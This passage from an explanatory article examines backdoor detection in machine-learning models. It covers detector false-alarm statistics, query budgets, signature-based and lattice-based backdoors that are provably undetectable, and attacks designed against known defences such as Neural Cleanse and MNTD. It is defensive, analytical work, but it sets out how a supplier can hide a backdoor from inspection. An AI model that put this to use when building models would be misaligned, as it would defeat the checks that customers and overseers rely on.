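| CIFAR-10 | 11 of 240 | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 of 240 | 28% | 81% | 97% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2 of 240 | 54% | 93% | 99% |

Two false alarms in 240 clean models are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.1% to 3% (95% confidence interval). If 1% of inspected models have backdoors, the share of correct alarms for Tiny-ImageNet could therefore be as low as 25% or as high as 91%.

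### What 30 clean models can show

Huang and colleagues tested BProm on 30 clean and 30 backdoored suspects. With 30 clean models, the measured false-alarm rate can only move in steps of 3.3 percentage points. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still have a 21% chance of flagging none of the 30, since 0.95³⁰ = 0.21. If a test produces no false alarms among n clean models, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is

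1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A detector that raises no false alarms on 30 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if 1% of models had a backdoor, fewer than 10% of the detector's alarms would be correct even if it caught every backdoor. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% requires testing 299 clean models without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000. Each model has to be trained separately, which explains why researchers rarely test so many.

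BProm raises false alarms in some of the paper's less favourable tests. When Huang and colleagues inspected traffic-sign models using SVHN house numbers as the new task, the AUROC against WaNet was 0.500 and the F1 was 0.667. Flagging all 60 models as backdoored would give exactly these figures. The results for BadNets (AUROC 0.867, F1 0.882) and Adap-Blend (0.933 and 0.937) match what BProm would score if it caught every backdoored model but wrongly flagged 8 and 4 of the 30 clean models, respectively. This reading assumes that the paper computed the AUROC from final verdicts instead of graded scores. If it did, 42 of the 210 verdicts on clean models across the seven attacks in that test were false alarms (20%), compared with 1 of 210 for CIFAR-10 models tested with the same house numbers.

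An inspector can reduce false alarms by running a second test on the flagged models. If the second test has the same error rates as the one in the market example and its errors are independent, it flags 81 of the 90 backdoored models and about 25 of the 495 clean ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms are correct. Saving a search that needs many queries, such as DeBackdoor, for the second test also reduces the total number of queries, because it would run on 585 models instead of 10,000.

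However, the errors of two tests may not be independent. Popovic and colleagues found that the triggers they recovered from clean models tended to favour one class in each of three datasets, including MNIST. A second trigger search could well flag the same clean models because of these natural backdoors. A test that doesn't search for triggers, such as MNTD with its learned queries, would be a better check.

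## Can a backdoor be hidden from every query-based test?

A customer who inspects a model wants to be able to trust a clean result no matter who built the model. Researchers test detectors on known attacks, so good scores cannot justify that much confidence. A mathematical result shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal.

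### Blind testing

The simplest test is to send the model many inputs and look for a wrong answer. If the trigger is present in a fraction ε of the inputs tried, N independent inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − ε)^N

If each query independently has a probability ε = 1/100,000 of triggering the backdoor, the chance that 10,000 queries all miss it is 0.90. A 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 300,000 queries. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the number of queries needed as ln(1/η)/ε, where η is the acceptable chance that every query misses.

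Real triggers can be far rarer. A 3 × 3 colour patch has 27 values with 256 levels each, so random pixels reproduce it exactly about once in 10⁶⁵ tries. Near-copies of a trigger often work too, which raises the rate, but ordinary photographs are still unlikely to contain one. The inspector also has to recognise when an input has triggered the backdoor, which requires knowing the right answer for every input.

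Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not always help. Srivastava considers a model whose triggers are scattered at random, with each possible input having a chance ε of being one. Any strategy with m queries hits a trigger with probability at most mε. For the figures above, this bound is 10%, barely higher than the 9.5% from blind testing. The proof assumes that the backdoored model answers exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent, so a miss provides no information about where to look next.

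Ordinary backdoored models violate this assumption, so detectors look for side effects of the backdoor. When each query provides a little evidence of these side effects, as with MNTD's tuned images, the inspector doesn't need a query that contains the trigger.

An attacker who wants to leave no side effects needs trigger inputs that are easy to make with a secret and practically impossible to make without it. Trigger inputs scattered at random would be as rare in deployment as in testing.

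### A backdoor that only a signature can open

Digital signatures have this property. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, without the bank finding out.

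They define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One trains the model and also returns a secret key. The other takes any input and the key, and produces a slightly altered input that the model classifies differently. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient inspector A, using queries alone, satisfies

| Pr[A flags h] − Pr[A flags h̃] | ≤ a negligible amount

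"Efficient" means that the inspector's running time grows no faster than some power of n, a security parameter comparable to the length of a key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n. Every efficient query-only test would therefore have an AUROC of practically 0.5.

The paper starts with a simpler backdoor, which is triggered when the input satisfies a secret checksum of n bits. A random input satisfies it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so at n = 40, a million random queries have about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the backdoor. However, anyone who collected enough triggered inputs could work out the checksum and use the backdoor too.

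A digital signature scheme removes that weakness. It has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and the public key is no help in producing them. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model returns the attacker's answer. If not, it returns whatever the honest model would have returned. The proof that queries cannot reveal this is short:

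1. The two models give identical answers on every input without a valid signature.
2. An inspector can therefore tell them apart only by sending an input with a valid signature.
3. Such an inspector could serve as a forger. Someone could run it, check each of its queries with the public key and keep the first valid signature.
4. If no efficient forger exists, no efficient inspector exists either.

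The inspector's advantage over guessing can't exceed the chance of forging a signature. If that chance is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so is the advantage, whatever the inspector computes from the model's answers. Prompting the model, sending tuned images and searching for a trigger therefore all fail. By contrast, an attacker who evades MNTD by training against it might still be caught by another detector.

The argument depends on secure signatures, which exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography would be insecure if they didn't. The input must also be large enough to hold a signature. A CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 eight-bit colour values, is easily large enough, but a loan form with a few short fields might not be.

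The definition also assumes that the inspector never sees a triggered input. This is true before deployment, but once the attacker uses the backdoor, the operator has a signed input and can query altered copies of it. In the basic construction, changing any signed detail invalidates the signature, so the model should return the answer it would give without the backdoor. An input-level test could look for that change in the answer, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the trigger survive small changes. Even with many signed examples, the operator could not sign a new input.

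The guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden covers only queries, so an inspector who can read the model's code may find the step that checks signatures. Even then, the code would not reveal an input that triggers the backdoor.

### When the inspector also has the weights

In some models, a backdoor can be hidden even from someone who inspects the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for random Fourier features, a method that combines the input values using a table of random numbers, takes cosines of the results and trains only a final layer. The attacker follows the training procedure but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution. Distinguishing the two distributions would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard.

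This is called white-box undetectability, and it is the stronger guarantee because an inspector who has the weights can also run every query-based test. The signature backdoor only has to keep the model's answers normal, while a white-box undetectable backdoor must also keep every number inside the model looking normal.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) used ordinary scientific Python libraries to build such a model with 64 inputs and 1,200 random features. It was 68.8% accurate on clean data, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The secret key changed 86.9% of its predictions, while a random key changed 48.9%, about what chance would give. With better parameters, the secret key changed at least 99.8% of predictions.

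Three statistical tests on the random numbers and three on the outputs found no significant difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. To check whether the tests were too weak to detect a difference, the team also compared two clean models and again found no difference. But that only shows that the tests don't raise false alarms. Detecting a cruder backdoor, planted for the purpose, would have been better evidence of their power.

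The output tests also used fixed sets of clean inputs, so no inspector chose queries based on earlier answers. The claim that adaptive queries fail still depends on the proof, whose hardness assumption concerns growing dimensions. Collins and colleagues say that the sizes they used, at most 128 inputs, may be too small for that assumption to be meaningful. They also note that the attacker risks leaving a recognisable pattern in the service's logs by adding the same secret offset to every input.

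An undetectable backdoor may not help the attacker much. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for the undetectable lattice-based backdoor constructed in 2022, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. In that respect, the backdoor gives its owner no advantage over an ordinary attacker.

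Their own construction does produce such a backdoor, which stays hidden even from an inspector with the weights and unlimited computing time. It applies to networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that shrinks an input of n numbers to m numbers, and whose later layers neither magnify nor compress differences too much. Any test's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, or 1% when a million numbers shrink to 100. For every input, someone with the key can find a different input that produces almost the same output. Clean networks of this type also have such pairs, so finding one, even by exhaustive search, would not prove tampering.

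This differs from a trigger that forces a chosen label. It can also be used legitimately, to prove who trained a model. The developer reveals the key, and anyone can then check it with two queries.

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the 2022 results to a class of neural networks and language models, as Bogdanov and colleagues describe. The extension depends on a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use, and the honest models must contain scrambled programs too.

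### Detection as a hypothesis test

Limits on detection also arise without cryptography. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a choice between two explanations of the training data. A fair coin decides whether all N training samples come from the clean distribution P₀ or some come from the attacker's distribution P_b. The detector receives the trained weights and some extra clean samples, and must determine which case occurred, where guessing would be wrong half the time.

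A universal detector would have to keep its error below some level α for every clean distribution and every attack. The only restriction is that P₀ and P_b differ by at least 1 − β in total variation, a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If there are infinitely many possible samples, no detector can guarantee an error rate below one half. If there are |X| possible samples and |X| is very large, the theorem requires roughly

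N ≥ √( β·|X|·ln(1/(2α)) )

A CIFAR-10 image can take 256³⁰⁷² forms. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the training set would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ samples, but it has 50,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is about 10 samples. The same limit applies to an inspector who can only query the model, because they know less than one who has the weights.

The square root can be explained with the birthday problem. Suppose, as an extreme case, that clean samples are spread evenly over all possible images and the attacker draws replacements from a secret thousandth of them. Each replacement looks like an ordinary sample, so only repeated images could reveal the attack. Repeats become likely only when N is near the square root of the size of the secret set.

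That case is far from any real attack. Photographs are not spread evenly over all possible pixel grids, and the theorem doesn't require the replaced data to plant a working trigger. The theorem also poses no obstacle to detection when β = 0, meaning that clean and poisoned samples never coincide. The traffic-sign attack may well be such a case, because in correctly labelled data no stop sign with a yellow square has the label "speed limit".

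The theorem establishes that a detector must assume something about the data or the attack. Pichler and colleagues draw this conclusion and add that detection can still succeed in specific settings. They also show an attack adapted to a known detector. The detector projects the data onto one direction and checks that the result has the expected distribution. The attacker replaced about half of 150 training points and shifted them so that this projection kept its distribution. The poisoned data passed the check (p = 0.24) but changed the classifier's boundary.

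### How many queries does finding a trigger take?

The signature argument relies on a limit on the inspector's computing time. Hwang and Seok remove that limit and count only queries. Their inspector knows the target class and a list of candidate triggers, and must return any candidate whose attack success rate (ASR) reaches a threshold τ.

The baseline is random sampling. The inspector draws L candidates, tries each on r fresh images and returns one whose measured ASR reaches τ. If a share ρ of candidates work, then

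Pr(failure) ≤ (1 − ρ)^L + 2L·e^(−2rη²)

The first term is the chance that none of the L candidates works. The second term covers measurement errors, where a small sample of images puts a candidate on the wrong side of the threshold. The second term is valid only if every candidate the inspector might draw has a true ASR at least η away from τ (a margin condition). For example, with τ = 0.7 and η = 0.2, each candidate must succeed on either at most 50% or at least 90% of images.

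To keep the failure probability at or below δ, these numbers are enough:

L = ⌈ln(2/δ)/ρ⌉ and r = ⌈ln(4L/δ)/(2η²)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For ρ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.2:

- L = ln(40)/0.01 = 368.9, so 369 candidates.
- r = ln(29,520)/0.08 = 128.7, so 129 images for each.
- The total is 369 × 129 = 47,601 queries.

Halving the margin to 0.1 raises the total to 190,035. If candidates can lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, this argument gives no finite budget. If only one candidate in a million works, testing the 3.7 million guesses mentioned earlier takes about 900 million queries at the original margin.

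These budgets are sufficient but not necessary, because an adaptive search can use each answer to choose the next query. How much this helps depends on details that common statistics don't capture. Hwang and Seok construct two families of models, FAST and SLOW. The inspector knows all the models in a family but not which one they are inspecting. Each model has exactly one working candidate, with the same ASRs in both families. The response frequencies also match, meaning that for any query, the same number of models in each family return each label.

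The families differ in which models return which label. In FAST, the labels from failed candidates act like the digits of a binary code, so each query halves the remaining possibilities. In SLOW, the first query also halves them, but most later queries separate only one model from the rest. The table shows the slowest path for families of 24 models.

| Queries made | Models still possible, FAST | Models still possible, SLOW |
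|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 3 |
| 6 | – | 2 |
| 7 | – | 1 |

The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the family's size in FAST and in proportion to it in SLOW. With 1,536 models, the best possible strategy needs 10 queries in FAST and 511 in SLOW. Even if a 5% chance of failure is acceptable, SLOW still needs at least 486.

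To check that real networks can behave this way, Hwang and Seok trained 168 ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, in families of 12, 24 and 48. The candidate triggers were 4 × 4 patterns in one corner of the image. All 6,048 responses matched the planned tables, and each working trigger succeeded on more than 99.9% of test images. The lowest accuracy on clean images was 94.5%, compared with 95.1% for the clean model they started from. The exact query counts therefore also hold for these networks. In the families of 48, they are 5 for FAST and 15 for SLOW.

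FAST loses its advantage if the service reports only whether the answer was the target class. Both families of 48 models then need 47 queries, because a failed candidate rules out just one model. Knowing which wrong label the model returned can therefore greatly reduce the number of queries needed. AEVA discards this information by reducing each label to +1 or −1.

It's unclear how much a practical search could gain by keeping the labels. The researchers trained these models to return informative labels for failed candidates and gave the inspector the complete tables. An ordinary backdoored model may return the picture's true class when a candidate fails, and the inspector would have no list of possible models.

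### Attacks aimed at known detectors

Some researchers have designed backdoors to resist particular kinds of inspection, but have not proved that these backdoors are undetectable. Hwang and Seok cite GRASP and BELT, both from 2024, as attacks that resist trigger inversion.

In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that stays dormant until a learned visual prompt and the trigger occur together. They report that six defences, including Neural Cleanse and MNTD, were largely ineffective against it. BProm was not among the six. It involves learning a prompt for the suspect model, but the experiments don't show whether that would expose the backdoor. A later detector might catch any of these three attacks, but catching the signature backdoor through queries would require breaking the signature scheme.

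### Ordinary poisoning remains detectable

The impossibility results concern the best attack available against a given inspector, and many attackers can't carry it out. The signature backdoor requires control over the program that computes the model's answers. A supplier or hosting company has that control, but someone who can only add altered pictures to a training set doesn't. With this weaker attack, how the model recognises the trigger depends on training, and the side effects are often measurable. AEVA's results show this even for services that return only labels.

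A query-only test therefore cannot guarantee that a model from an arbitrary supplier is clean, but it can still be useful against ordinary poisoning. Suppose that 10 of the 100 backdoors in the earlier market of 10,000 models are signature backdoors. The test catches 90% of the ordinary ones but flags only about 5% of the signature ones, because it can't distinguish them from clean models. Ordinary backdoors fall from 0.9% of all models to about 0.1% of those that pass, while the share with signature backdoors stays at 0.1%.

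Reducing that remaining risk requires measures that do not depend on detection. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring the supplier to prove that it ran the agreed training program. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the attack on random Fourier features changes only those. Producing it would take the supplier considerably more computing than training alone, and the approach suits customers who are buying computing power better than those who rely on the supplier's expertise. Further training by the customer does not reliably remove a backdoor, because a supplier can build a backdoored network that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

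An operator limited to queries can add random noise to several copies of each input and average the model's answers. If the noise is large compared with the change that activates the backdoor, that change hardly affects the average. The operator doesn't need to know whether a backdoor exists, and the method takes only a fixed number of queries per input. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a trigger that makes a larger change.
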